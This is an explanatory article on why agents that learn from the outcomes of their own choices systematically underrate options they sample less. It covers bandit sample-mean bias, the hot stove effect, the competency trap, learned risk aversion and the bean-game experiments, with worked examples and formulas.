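# Systematic biases in agents that learn from the outcomes of their own actions

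## How an agent learns from its own choices

Many agents learn what works by trying it. A physician gives a patient one of two drugs, a firm tries a new production method in a plant, or a program picks an advertisement to show a visitor, and the result guides the next choice. The agent sees the result of its own choice but usually not what the alternative would have produced. It therefore collects many results for the options it already thought were good and few for the others. Statisticians and organizational researchers have shown that this kind of experience produces errors in a predictable direction, and that some of these errors remain even when the agent's arithmetic is correct.

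An "agent" here is anything that chooses repeatedly and adjusts to the results, whether a person, an organization or an algorithm. An option is one of the things it can choose. Researchers in bandit theory, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies such choices, call an option an "arm", while those who study organizations mostly call it a "routine".

### The learning loop

The agent starts with an estimate of each option's average payoff. It chooses an option, usually taking those estimates into account, and observes the payoff. It then revises its estimate for that option, leaves the others unchanged, and chooses again.

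*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) formalizes the loop. Before round t, the agent has a list of every option it has chosen and every payoff it has received. A sampling rule uses this list to assign each option a probability. The agent draws an option with those probabilities, receives a payoff, and adds both to the list. The rule can range from choosing at random to always choosing the option that has done best so far. Sampling is adaptive when past results affect which option the agent tries next, or how often.

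Classical statistics instead assumed a fixed random sample, in which the experimenter decides in advance how many observations to take from each option and does not change that number in response to early results. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, attributed the long dominance of this assumption partly to mathematical difficulty and partly to the habit of consulting the statistician, if at all, only after the experiment was over. A plan that responds to the data can often reach a given reliability with far fewer observations, and it can spare the agent a long series of trials on an option that is clearly not working.

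Some learners also see foregone payoffs, which are what the options they did not choose would have yielded. An investor who picks one of two listed shares can look up the other's price the next day, but a manager who hires one of two candidates does not see how the other would have done the job. The distinction matters enough in theory that Slivkins (2019) gives the two kinds of feedback separate chapters in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*.

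Experimenters can choose whether to show people foregone payoffs. In *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment*, an eye-tracking study, twenty people each chose between two lotteries 80 times. In 40 trials they saw only the outcome of the lottery they picked, and in the other 40 they saw both outcomes. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* used the same contrast to test how well people adapt when payoffs shift partway through an experiment. When the shift was an improvement, people who saw only their own payoffs chose the better option 44% of the time in the second period, against 52% for people who saw both. When the shift was a decline, the figures were 67% and 64%. Missing information thus seems to hurt mainly when a neglected option gets better. It does not fully explain why people adapt poorly to improvements, since even those who saw both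 payoffs adapted less well to improvements than to declines.

### The bandit problem and its terms

The standard model of how an agent learns from its own choices is the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In the basic version, the averages don't change, and the agent's choices don't affect which options are available later.

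The sample mean of an option is the average of the payoffs the agent has observed from it so far. If the agent has chosen option k a total of N times and those payoffs sum to S, the sample mean is S/N. N is set in advance in a fixed sample, but it is random under adaptive sampling because good early payoffs tend to raise it and bad ones tend to lower it.

Bias is the gap between the expected value of an estimate and the true value:

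bias = E[estimate] − true average payoff

The expected value is the average over many imagined repetitions of the entire process, each starting from scratch with new random outcomes. One agent's estimate can therefore be wrong even when the bias is zero, because errors above and below the truth cancel out across repetitions. A bias of −1 means that estimates are too low by 1 on average.

Under the greedy rule, the agent always chooses the option with the highest current estimate. Exploration means choosing an option to learn more about it, even though another looks better now. The greedy rule does not account for how little the agent may know about the second-ranked option, although it looks sensible at any single moment.

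Regret measures what the agent's ignorance costs. It is the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Over n rounds,

regret = n × (average payoff of the best option) − (expected total payoff of the agent)

An agent can have badly biased estimates but little regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option. For example, it may greatly underrate an option that really is inferior, but it loses nothing by avoiding that option. A method that reduces bias therefore may not reduce regret, and vice versa.

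### Two research traditions

James March and colleagues brought the subject into research on organizations. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March described firms that become more likely to use a routine after it meets a target and less likely after it misses one. In 1975, March and Johan Olsen studied learning under ambiguity, where it is unclear what happened or why. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviewed this literature and described the ways in which experience misleads. It used "routine" broadly, to include rules, strategies and technologies as well as the beliefs that support them. By the 1990s, according to *The myopia of learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993), many strategists had come to regard the ability to learn as a lasting competitive advantage, which made these warnings timely.

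The mathematical tradition goes back to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who was troubled by medical trials that keep assigning treatments without regard to which appears to be doing better. In 1952 Robbins restated the problem as a choice between two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar won for every head. He saw this as a simplified form of the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". He also measured the loss per toss "due to ignorance", a forerunner of regret. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average, while one who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most about 17 cents in the long run. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. The player tosses the coin with the higher sample mean, except at preset and increasingly rare times reserved for each coin. Lai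 and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, explain that the name "bandit" comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms.

### Two ways to update an estimate

The agent needs some procedure for folding a new payoff into an old estimate. The simplest is the running average. When the nth payoff from an option arrives,

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (payoff − old estimate)

The term in the last brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent got and what it expected. The agent moves its estimate 1/n of the way towards the new payoff. This gives exactly the sample mean, and the agent has to remember only the estimate and the count. The fraction shrinks with each payoff, so the hundredth payoff moves the estimate only one hundredth of the way.

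The weighted rule replaces the shrinking fraction with a constant b, greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

new estimate = old estimate + b × (payoff − old estimate)

Under the weighted rule, recent payoffs count for more than old ones. The latest has weight b, the one before it b(1 − b), the one before that b(1 − b)², and so on back to the starting estimate, whose weight shrinks but never reaches zero. Suppose an option pays 5, 3, 5 and 3 in turn, and the agent takes the first payoff as its starting estimate. The running average goes 5, 4, 4.33, 4. With b = 0.5, the weighted rule gives 5, 4, 4.5, 3.75, and its estimate keeps swinging as long as the payoffs do. This sensitivity to recent payoffs is a drawback when options are stable but an advantage when they drift, because the running average becomes very slow to reflect a change.

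Neither rule changes the estimate for an option the agent has stopped choosing, because without a payoff there is no surprise to learn from.

### Five rounds with two options

Suppose option A gives a reward of 3 or 5, and option B gives a reward of 2 or 10, each with equal chance. The true average is 4 for A and 6 for B, but the agent does not know that B is better. It tries each option once, then follows the greedy rule, and updates its estimates by the running average.

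Shin and colleagues suggest imagining a complete table of payoffs, filled in at random before the experiment begins. The agent then uncovers one entry at a time. In the version below, each row is a round, and the payoffs in parentheses are from options the agent didn't choose, so it never sees them.

| Round | Choice | A pays | B pays | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | (10) | 5 | none yet |
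| 2 | B | (3) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 3 | (10) | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 5 | (2) | 4.33 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 3 | (10) | 4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the agent's estimate of A's average payoff is exactly right, but its estimate of B's is 4 too low. B would have yielded 10 in rounds 1, 3 and 5, but the agent chose A in those rounds and never saw those payoffs. Later rounds will not correct the error. A never yields less than 3, so its average stays above the agent's estimate of 2 for B, and the greedy rule keeps choosing A. Each choice of A yields 2 less on average than B would, so the agent's regret is 8 after four choices of A and grows by 2 with every further round.

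A learner that saw both columns would have ranked B first after every round, and its final averages would have been 3.8 for A and 6.8 for B.

A learner on a fixed schedule, choosing A in odd rounds and B in even ones, would have received 2 from B in both rounds 2 and 4 and finished with the same estimate of 2. But it would have tried B again in round 6 regardless of that estimate. Its luck was also as likely to be good as bad, so the two would cancel over many repetitions, whereas for the greedy agent they do not.

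### Three sources of error

The first source of error is an unrepresentative sample, which can mislead even an agent that averages its data correctly. By the end of round 3 in the example, the agent has tried each option once and made one greedy choice. Half the time, B's first payoff is 2, so the agent turns to A and its estimate of B stays at 2. The other half of the time, B's first payoff is 10, so the agent chooses B again and its estimate becomes either 6 or 10, which is 8 on average. The expected estimate of B is therefore the average of 2 and 8, or 5. The true value is 6, so the bias is −1. If the agent had committed in advance to trying B twice, its estimate would be 2, 6, 6 or 10 with equal probability, and the expected estimate would be 6.

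Both agents did the same arithmetic correctly. But the greedy agent kept sampling after a lucky first result, so later results could dilute it, and stopped after an unlucky one, which left the low estimate in place. This asymmetry underlies the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. More sophisticated updating does not always prevent the bias. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, finds that most learners who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior belief with evidence, also underestimate an option's value. In organizations, success can make the problem worse. Levitt and March point out that ordinary learning tends to stabilize routines and so extinguish the experimentation that learning depends on.

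An agent may also be wrong about what caused its payoffs, even if its record of them is complete and its averages are exact. If a firm changes its sales method at the start of a boom, its sales will rise with almost any method. Levitt and March note that everyday experience is a poor experimental design for separating causes, since many things change together and other organizations are adapting at the same time. People also pay too little attention to sample size, assume that big effects must have big causes, and give too much credit to deliberate action. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when the resulting lesson feels convincing but the link between action and outcome is wrong.

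The remaining source of bias is that the options themselves may change with use. The basic bandit problem rules this out, but most skills and technologies work this way. An organization that adopts a software system gets better at using it, so its results soon reflect practice as well as the quality of the software. Suppose a familiar method now yields 5, while a new one yields 4 at first and would yield 8 after a year of practice. An agent that measures both without error will find 5 and 4, and will keep the familiar method. This is the core of the competency trap, in which practice keeps an inferior method ahead of a superior one that the agent hasn't practised. Foregone payoffs, which would have helped the agent in the five-round example, don't help here because they would show only the 4 that the new method yields without practice.

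## Why options abandoned early stay underrated

An agent avoids an option it underrates, so it gets no new payoffs that could correct the error, as happened with option B in the five-round example. Overrating an option does get corrected, because the agent chooses that option again and sees what it pays.

Denrell and March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits down on a hot stove lid. The cat wisely never sits on a hot lid again, but it also avoids cold ones, so it never learns that they are safe.

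Denrell and March used the effect to question the usual explanation that people and organizations avoid risk and resist change because of temperament or culture. Any process that repeats what has succeeded can produce the same behaviour, whether that is one agent learning from its results or competition in which successful practices spread. Such a process works against options that look worse at first than they are. This affects novel options and especially risky ones, because the payoffs of risky options vary widely and a good one can easily start with a very bad result. Psychologists have since used the effect to explain some of people's risk aversion and distrust of others.

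### A learner that cuts back instead of quitting

In early theory, a bad experience could lead the agent to drop an option altogether. Often, though, agents keep choosing the option, but less frequently. Denrell gives the example of an animal that believes plant A is more nourishing than plant B, so it searches for A but still eats any B it finds on the way. Similarly, a firm may prefer graduates of one university but hire a few from another when too many of its offers fall through. Denrell proves that the bias persists in these milder cases and illustrates it with a learner that has only two periods and one option.

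The option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In the first period, the learner observes two payoffs. If their average is positive, the learner observes ten more in the second period, but if it is negative, only one more. The learner then takes the plain average of all the payoffs it has seen.

Good and bad starts are equally likely, and equally large on average. What differs is how much of the final average they make up.

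| Average of first two payoffs | Its expected size | Further payoffs | Share of the first two in the final average | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.564 | 10 | 2/12 | +0.094 |
| Negative | −0.564 | 1 | 2/3 | −0.376 |

The further payoffs average zero in both cases, so they tend to move the average toward zero. After a lucky start, ten more payoffs bring the expected average down to +0.094, while after an unlucky start, a single one brings it up only to −0.376. The expected final average is halfway between these, at −0.141, which is also the bias because the true value is zero.

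Most learners also end up underestimating the option. About 80% of those with a bad start still have a negative average at the end, as do about 37% of those with a good start. In total, 58.5% of all learners end below zero (Denrell reports 58.7%).

The general formula for this set-up is

bias = − [σ√k × (h − l)] / [√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

k is the number of payoffs in the first period, and σ is their standard deviation. The learner takes h more payoffs if the first average is above a threshold c, and l more otherwise. The true average is zero, so c is also the distance between the threshold and the true average.

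If the learner takes as many further payoffs after a good start as after a bad one (h = l), the sample size doesn't depend on the first results and the bias vanishes. If the learner takes ten more payoffs after a bad start and one more after a good start, the bias is +0.141. An inspector who returns more often to factories that did badly on the first visit would therefore tend to overrate them. The bias grows with noise, reaching −0.705 in the original example when the standard deviation is 5.

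The last factor in the formula concerns the threshold. The bias is greatest when the threshold equals the true average, because the learner's sample size then depends on luck. If the threshold in the original example were 1 instead of 0, most learners would take the small sample whatever their luck, and the bias would shrink to −0.052.

Denrell's general theorem doesn't need the normal distribution or the two fixed sample sizes. It holds for any payoff distribution with a finite average, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. If the second sample has n payoffs, the first impression makes up k/(k + n) of the final average, and

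bias = Cov(first average, k/(k + n))

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is negative because good first impressions lead to large samples, in which they carry little weight. Denrell proves the same result for the weighted update rule, provided that the learner starts from a correct estimate. If payoffs have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, more than half of all learners also end with an average below the true value.

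### Choice rules that produce the bias

Agents usually choose among several options over many rounds. In a sequential clinical trial, for instance, doctors may assign more patients to the treatments that show early promise. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved that if the rule for choosing treatments meets two conditions, the average results of such a trial underestimate, in expectation, how well every treatment works, including the best one.

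- **Exploit.** Hold everything else fixed, including how often the agent has tried the option and what it has seen from the others. If the rule chooses the option when its sample mean is low, it must also choose it when its sample mean is higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the rule passes over an option, that option's payoffs have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

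Most simple rules meet the second condition, but some sensible ones do not. For example, a doctor might take the failure of one antibiotic as a reason to prefer a second drug over a third. This violates the condition because the first drug's results affect the choice between the other two. When there are only two options, Exploit alone is enough.

Under these conditions, the expected sample mean of any option after any preset number of rounds is at or below its true average. The two are equal only if the option's payoffs don't affect how often the agent chooses it.

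The greedy rule meets both conditions, and so do several rules that explore. The ε-greedy rule is greedy most of the time but picks an option at random with a small probability ε. Upper confidence bound rules add a bonus to the estimates of options the agent has rarely tried. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Exploring in these ways can reduce the bias but doesn't change its direction.

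The smallest example has two options and three rounds. Option 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability μ1 and 0 otherwise, and option 2 does the same with probability μ2, so μ1 and μ2 are the true average rewards. The agent tries each option once. In round 3 it chooses the one that gave the higher reward, or option 1 if they tied.

To find the bias for option 1, compare this agent with one that always tries option 1 twice, whose sample mean is unbiased. The two agents differ only if option 1 paid 0 and option 2 paid 1, which happens with probability (1 − μ1)μ2. In that case a second trial would have raised the estimate of option 1 from 0 to μ1/2 on average. The greedy agent skips that trial and stays at 0. Multiplying the probability by the missing correction gives

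bias of option 1 = −½ μ1(1 − μ1)μ2

For option 2, compare the greedy agent with one that tries option 2 only once. The greedy agent tries it a second time only if option 2 paid 1 and option 1 paid 0, which happens with probability μ2(1 − μ1). Its estimate of option 2 then drops from 1 to (1 + μ2)/2 on average, a fall of (1 − μ2)/2. So

bias of option 2 = −½ μ2(1 − μ2)(1 − μ1)

The agent underestimates option 1 on average because it doesn't correct an unlucky zero. It also underestimates option 2 because it tries that option again after a lucky 1 but never after a zero. If both options pay off half the time, the bias in each estimate is −0.0625.

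The better option can have the larger bias. When μ1 = 0.9 and μ2 = 0.8, the bias is −0.036 for option 1 and −0.008 for option 2. The size of the bias depends on how much a single result changes the agent's later choices. Nie and colleagues argue that this influence is strongest when the gap between an option and its rival is moderate. If the rival is far ahead, the agent will neglect the option whatever its results, and if the two are very close, one bad result does not keep the agent from choosing the option for long.

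They tested this with an upper confidence bound rule, three options and 500 rounds. As they moved the true averages further apart, the bias of the second-best option grew. The bias of the worst option grew at first and then shrank, because once its true average was far enough below the others, chance variation in its results hardly affected how often the rule chose it.

The theorem covers each option separately, but in simulations the agent often underrated several at once. With five options and 100 rounds, at least three had sample means below their true averages in 66% of 10,000 trials under the greedy rule. The figure was about 74% under the upper confidence bound rule. It would have been 50% if each option had been equally likely to be overrated or underrated, independently of the others.

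### Why the sign is negative

Shin and colleagues derived an exact expression for the bias that holds for any rule for choosing options:

bias = − Cov(sample mean, number of trials) / expected number of trials

The derivation starts from the total payoff the agent has received from the option. The agent decides to try the option before it sees what the option will pay this time. Its decision can depend on past luck but not on the luck to come, so each trial adds the true average μ to the total in expectation. If N is the number of trials,

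E[total payoff] = μ × E[N]

The total payoff is also the sample mean times N. The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values plus the covariance, so

E[sample mean] × E[N] + Cov(sample mean, N) = μ × E[N]

Dividing by E[N] and rearranging gives the expression for the bias.

The earlier example with options A and B provides a check. By the end of round 3, half of the greedy agents have tried B once and estimate it at 2, while the other half have tried it twice and estimate it at 8 on average. The expected number of trials is 1.5 and the covariance is also 1.5, so the bias is −1.5/1.5 = −1, the same as before.

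Suppose 1,000 of the agents in this example pooled all their payoffs from B and divided by the total number of trials. The 500 unlucky agents would contribute 500 payoffs that sum to 1,000, and the 500 lucky agents would contribute 1,000 payoffs that sum to about 8,000. The pooled average would be about 9,000/1,500, or 6, which is B's true average, so the individual payoffs are a fair sample. If the agents averaged their 1,000 estimates instead, they would get about 5. This is too low because each agent contributes one estimate regardless of how much evidence it has, which gives an unlucky agent's single payoff the same weight as a lucky agent's two.

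Most learners try an option more often after good payoffs, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. On a fixed schedule, the number of trials doesn't depend on the payoffs, so both are zero. The inspector returns to the factories that did badly, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

Shin and colleagues also found a simpler condition that guarantees a negative bias: the sampling rule is what they call optimistic. This means that raising one of an option's payoffs, with all other possible payoffs unchanged, never makes the agent choose that option fewer times. The condition covers every rule that meets both of Nie and colleagues' conditions, as well as some that do not.

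The result applies when the option and the number of rounds are both chosen in advance. If the agent stops as soon as the outcomes look good, or reports only the best-performing option, the bias can be positive.

### Long-run bias when recent payoffs count more

So far the agent has mostly used plain averages. *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) calculates the long-run size of the bias for an agent that has two options and uses the weighted rule, where b is the weight of the newest payoff.

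Their agent does not always choose the option with the higher estimate. It gives each option a score of

e^(s × estimate + π)

and chooses each with a probability equal to its share of the two scores. The number s measures how sensitive choices are to estimates. At s = 0 the agent ignores its estimates, and as s grows it behaves more and more like a greedy agent. The number π stands for anything outside the agent's own experience that leads it back to an option. Le Mens and colleagues call it popularity, since people often try what others choose. A doctor may have to keep using a hospital's standard treatment, for example, even after some poor results with it.

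Suppose the payoffs are normally distributed with true averages μ1 and μ2 and a common standard deviation σ. After many rounds, the expected estimate of option 1 is

E[estimate of option 1] = μ1 − [s × b/(2 − b)] × σ² × w1

where

w1 = e^(−sμ1) / [e^(−sμ1) + e^(π1 − π2) × e^(−sμ2)]

The same formula with the labels swapped applies to option 2. Since w1 and w2 both lie between 0 and 1, the agent underrates both options. Since w1 and w2 add up to 1, the total underestimate is always s × b/(2 − b) × σ², and the options' quality and popularity determine how it is split between them.

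The term b/(2 − b) × σ² is the long-run variance of the estimate around the true value for an option that the agent chooses every round. The total bias is this variance times the sensitivity of choices to estimates.

In an example from Le Mens and colleagues, option 1 has a true average of 2 and option 2 has a true average of 2.5, with σ = 2, b = 0.5 and s = 1. The total underestimate is 1.33. The formula gives the following long-run estimates for three levels of relative popularity.

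| Popularity of option 1 minus that of option 2 | Expected estimate of option 1 (true value 2) | Expected estimate of option 2 (true value 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.77 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.41 |

When the two options are equally popular, the agent underrates both but still ranks them correctly on average. When the inferior option, option 1, is popular enough, the agent ranks it higher on average. The agent keeps returning to option 1 after bad results, so it can correct an estimate that is too low, while its mistakes about option 2 persist. It doesn't treat popularity as a sign of quality, and it may not know which option is more popular.

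Three conditions enlarge the bias:

- **Noisy payoffs.** The bias is proportional to σ², so doubling the standard deviation makes it four times as large.
- **Heavy weight on new results.** Raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 raises b/(2 − b) from 0.05 to 0.33, which makes the bias more than six times as large.
- **Choices that are sensitive to estimates.** The total bias grows in proportion to s. At equal popularity, most of the increase falls on the inferior option.

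This fits an earlier finding by Denrell and March that agents become more willing to try risky and new options when they adapt slowly, imprecisely or with unreliable memories. Slow adaptation corresponds to a small b and imprecise adaptation to a small s. But Denrell and March also point out that such agents stay longer with options that really are poor.

Popularity can raise or lower the expected estimate of an option, depending on who it brings back. People who dislike the option tend to raise their estimates after another trial, so popularity raises the expected estimate if it mainly brings them back. It can lower the expected estimate if it mainly brings back people who already like the option, because their estimates tend to fall.

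To see which case is more realistic, Le Mens and colleagues analysed data on 455,903 members of a hotel group's loyalty programme. Each had rated a first stay from 1 to 10, and 62,182 of them returned to the same hotel within 180 days. The researchers measured a hotel's popularity by the number of ratings it had received on TripAdvisor in the year before the stay.

Satisfied guests were more likely to return, and popularity mattered mainly for dissatisfied ones. An increase of one standard deviation in popularity (51 ratings) raised the estimated odds of a return by about 8% for a guest who gave a rating of 1 and lowered them by about 3% for a guest who gave a 10. The data support the model's assumptions about who comes back, but they do not measure the bias itself, because the analysis does not follow how guests' opinions changed after further stays.

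The model may also explain why groups come to dislike each other's tastes. Suppose teenagers avoid their parents' music because they don't want to be seen listening to it. They may have no opinion of it at first, but anyone who happens to hear a few bad songs is unlikely to listen again. If the avoidance is strong enough, almost the entire underestimate of s × b/(2 − b) × σ² falls on the parents' music. The parents underrate the teenagers' music in the same way, even if the two kinds are equally good.

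### Whether a rational learner would correct for it

One objection is that these agents are naive because they give an average of three payoffs as much weight as an average of twelve, even though the smaller sample is much less reliable. A rational learner would account for sample size, so one might expect it to avoid the bias.

Denrell tested this with learners who use Bayes' rule. Each learner faces one option, whose true average comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance σu². The learner knows this distribution, called the prior, but not the true average of its own option. Its payoffs vary around that true average with variance σe². After n payoffs with sample mean x̄, its estimate is

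estimate = [σu² × x̄ + (σe²/n) × m] / [σu² + σe²/n]

When n is small, the estimate stays close to m, so a few bad results do not make the learner very pessimistic. As n grows, the estimate moves towards the sample mean.

This solves the problem in one sense, because the average estimate over all learners equals m no matter how the sample size depends on the early results (Denrell's Theorem 4). A rational learner cannot expect its next payoffs to move its estimate in a particular direction, because it would already have moved the estimate that way. The expected estimate after the second period therefore equals the estimate after the first, and so on back to m. This holds for any payoff distribution, but only if the learner knows the correct prior.

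The result is an average over learners whose options differ in quality, so estimates of a particular option can still be wrong on average. If m is 0, both variances are 1 and an option's true average is 5, the expected estimate after one payoff is only 2.5. These errors cancel out across learners because those with unusually bad options tend to overestimate them.

But even when estimates are right on average, most learners can end up with one that is too low. Denrell's Theorem 5 applies when the prior and the payoffs are both normal and the learner takes a larger second sample after a better first impression. More than half of learners then end with an estimate below m, although only half of the options are really below m.

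For example, suppose the learners again observe two payoffs, followed by ten more if their estimate is positive and one more if it is negative. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1. When the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 around the true average, 53.4% of learners end with a negative estimate. With a standard deviation of 5, 57.7% do. (Denrell gives 5 as the variance here, but 57.7% matches a standard deviation of 5.) If the learners had fixed their sample sizes in advance, 50% would have ended with a negative estimate in both cases.

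The two theorems are compatible because the distribution of estimates is lopsided. Learners with a good start collect twelve payoffs, enough evidence for a strongly positive estimate. Those with a bad start collect only three, so most of their estimates are mildly negative. In the noisier case, the positive estimates must be about 36% further from zero on average than the negative ones for the two groups to balance. Most learners would therefore rate their option below average, even though the average of all the learners' estimates is unbiased.

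It is still puzzling that the Bayesian estimate approaches the plain sample mean as σu² grows, because Denrell's first theorem shows that the sample mean is biased. But when σu² is large, options differ so much in quality that nearly all of them are either so good or so bad that noise in the first two payoffs has almost no effect on the sample size. The bias of the sample mean depends on that effect, so it becomes negligible too.

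Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, showed that systematic errors can also arise in learners who process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about. This can happen when the search for information is "interested", meaning that the learner cares about the payoffs it gets while learning. Even a rational learner may then favour options whose results are easier to observe, which could help explain why people prefer popular products or members of their own group. Such a preference is therefore not enough to show that people are reasoning badly.

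The objection is therefore partly right. Rational updating removes the bias in the average estimate, at least for a learner with the correct prior, but the learner still misses the payoffs from options it chose to stop trying. Denrell notes that trying them again may not be worthwhile if the early trials went very badly.

### When the bias fades

After one trial of each option, the sample means are still unbiased, because the agent has not yet acted on them. In simulations by Le Mens and colleagues, the average estimate began at the true value and fell over the following rounds before levelling off. They therefore expect the bias to matter most for things people experience repeatedly, such as restaurants, colleagues or investments, and less for those they try only once or twice.

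Whether the bias lasts depends on whether the agent keeps trying the option. If the agent uses plain averages, the bias disappears as the number of trials grows without limit, because early bad luck makes up an ever smaller part of the average. The ε-greedy rule guarantees that the agent keeps trying every option. With two options and ε = 0.1, it picks the lower-rated one about once every 20 rounds. Nie and colleagues found that the bias under this rule was −0.25 after 16 rounds but essentially zero in long experiments.

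An agent following the greedy rule may never return to an option after an unlucky start. In the same set-up, with true averages of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1, the bias was −0.32 after 16 rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000. With five options, the bias was −0.21 after 1,000 rounds.

The upper confidence bound rule falls between the two. In the three-option simulation, the bias in its estimate of the best option soon approached zero, because the rule identified that option and then chose it most of the time. The inferior options remained underrated for much longer. This adds little to the agent's regret, but it matters to anyone using the same data to estimate how good those options are.

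With the weighted rule, continued trials do not eliminate the bias. The agent modelled by Le Mens and colleagues always has some chance of choosing either option, so it never abandons one for good. But its estimates keep fluctuating because recent payoffs always count for more than old ones. With b = 0.5, an estimate is only about as stable as an average of three payoffs, even after thousands of trials. A few bad results can make the agent avoid an option at any time, and the long-run bias shrinks only if the agent lowers b, reacts less strongly to its estimates or has some other reason to return.

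## Learned risk aversion and mistaken distrust

An investor who always picks bonds over shares, or a manager who never delegates, may have had a bad early result with the option they now avoid and seen nothing since that would change their mind. Someone who sees only their choices can easily mistake this learned avoidance for a natural dislike of risk or distrust of others.

### How a risk-neutral learner comes to prefer a sure payoff

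A risk-neutral agent cares only about average payoffs, so a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 should be equally attractive to it. James March's *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996) used simulations to show that learning from experience can still push an agent's choices towards caution, or in some circumstances towards risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) developed a formal theory of the process.

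Suppose the agent knows that option A always pays 5, but has to learn about option B, which pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, by trying it. The agent starts with B and switches to A only if the average of B's payoffs drops below 5. The switch is permanent, because A always pays 5 and the agent's estimate of B no longer changes.

Half of all agents get 0 from B on the first trial and leave it at once. The others get 10 and keep sampling B until the zeros outnumber the tens.

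| Rounds played | Share of agents that have switched to A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 10 | 75.4% |
| 100 | 92.0% |

Given enough rounds, nearly every agent ends up choosing A, although B pays just as much on average. None of the agents is averse to variation. Each has correctly averaged its own results and found that B paid less than 5. They lose nothing by giving up on B in this case. If B paid 0 or 12 instead, half of them would still stop choosing it after the first round, and each of those would then lose an average of 1 per round.

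Giving up on B quickly is the best this agent can do in a short game. Suppose it has five rounds to play and initially considers every possible chance of a 10 equally likely. After a single 0, it puts the chance of a 10 on the next trial at one third. Switching to A for the remaining four rounds yields 20, while the best plan that begins with another trial of B yields only 18.67 on average, even allowing for what the agent would learn from the trial. The agent should therefore switch, and at least 62.5% of such agents choose A in the last round. In a longer game the agent should tolerate more zeros, but enough of them should still make it switch. Denrell shows more generally that a risk-neutral agent with an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure thing to a variable option with the same average and a symmetric distribution.

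Whether agents learn to avoid risk depends partly on whether the variable option's outcomes are symmetric around their average. If the option usually yields slightly more than its average and occasionally far less, most agents begin with good results, and Denrell finds that they can become risk seeking.

Other learning rules give similar results. *Learning to deal with risk* simulated learners that chose repeatedly between options with the same average payoff but different variability. The learners became risk averse on average, more so when the payoffs were gains and when one option was certain. People also tend to overvalue sure gains and to gamble more readily when they face losses, so learning could explain some risk attitudes that seem built in.

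The same explanation may apply to firms. Researchers had usually explained the link between a firm's performance and its risk taking by changes in its appetite for risk. *Organizational Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2008) shows that a simple model in which firms merely avoid activities that have gone badly can explain the link. Denrell has since pointed to Dittmar and Duchin (2016), who used field data to argue that the hot stove effect can explain how much risk individual executives take. But field data allow other explanations, because executives do not have bad experiences at random. An executive who has had heavy losses may have missed good results that came later, but may also have learned correctly that the business was bad. Experiments can separate these possibilities because the experimenter controls what people see.

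### Good beans and bad beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, built a computer game in which players survive by eating beans. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles. Eating some kinds adds 10 units of energy, and eating others removes 10. A player who refuses a bean doesn't learn its effect.

In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times. They lost one unit of energy per turn whatever they did, and earned 5 cents for every unit left at the end. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They classified 77% of the bad beans correctly, but only 61% of the good ones. During the game they had learned to stop eating bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. The hot stove effect would explain this, since a player who wrongly rejects a good bean gets no feedback that could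 correct the mistake.

If this explanation is right, people who accept more beans should show a smaller gap between good and bad beans. Fazio and colleagues tested this by changing the stakes for 137 students. Good beans gained 10 points and bad ones lost only 2 for some students, while the amounts were reversed for the others. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second 63%, and the gap was smaller in the first group. A subtler test used 130 students. Between rounds, they solved mazes in which an animal was either looking for food or escaping a predator, and the game's instructions were worded to match, in terms of winning points or of not losing them. Students given the food mazes accepted 69% of the beans and those given the predator mazes 56%, and the gap was again smaller in the group that accepted more.

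In the final experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, saying either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. Some of these tips were wrong. Students wrongly told that the beans were good tried them, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Most of those wrongly told that the beans were bad avoided them through all 15 encounters. In the sorting test, they did much worse on these beans than any other group. A minority ignored the tip, tried the beans and learned that they were good.

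### Missing news or bad news

A simpler explanation for the gap is that people may pay more attention to bad results. Psychologists have found in many settings that negative information influences judgment more than positive information does, and a player who thinks longer about bad beans will remember them better.

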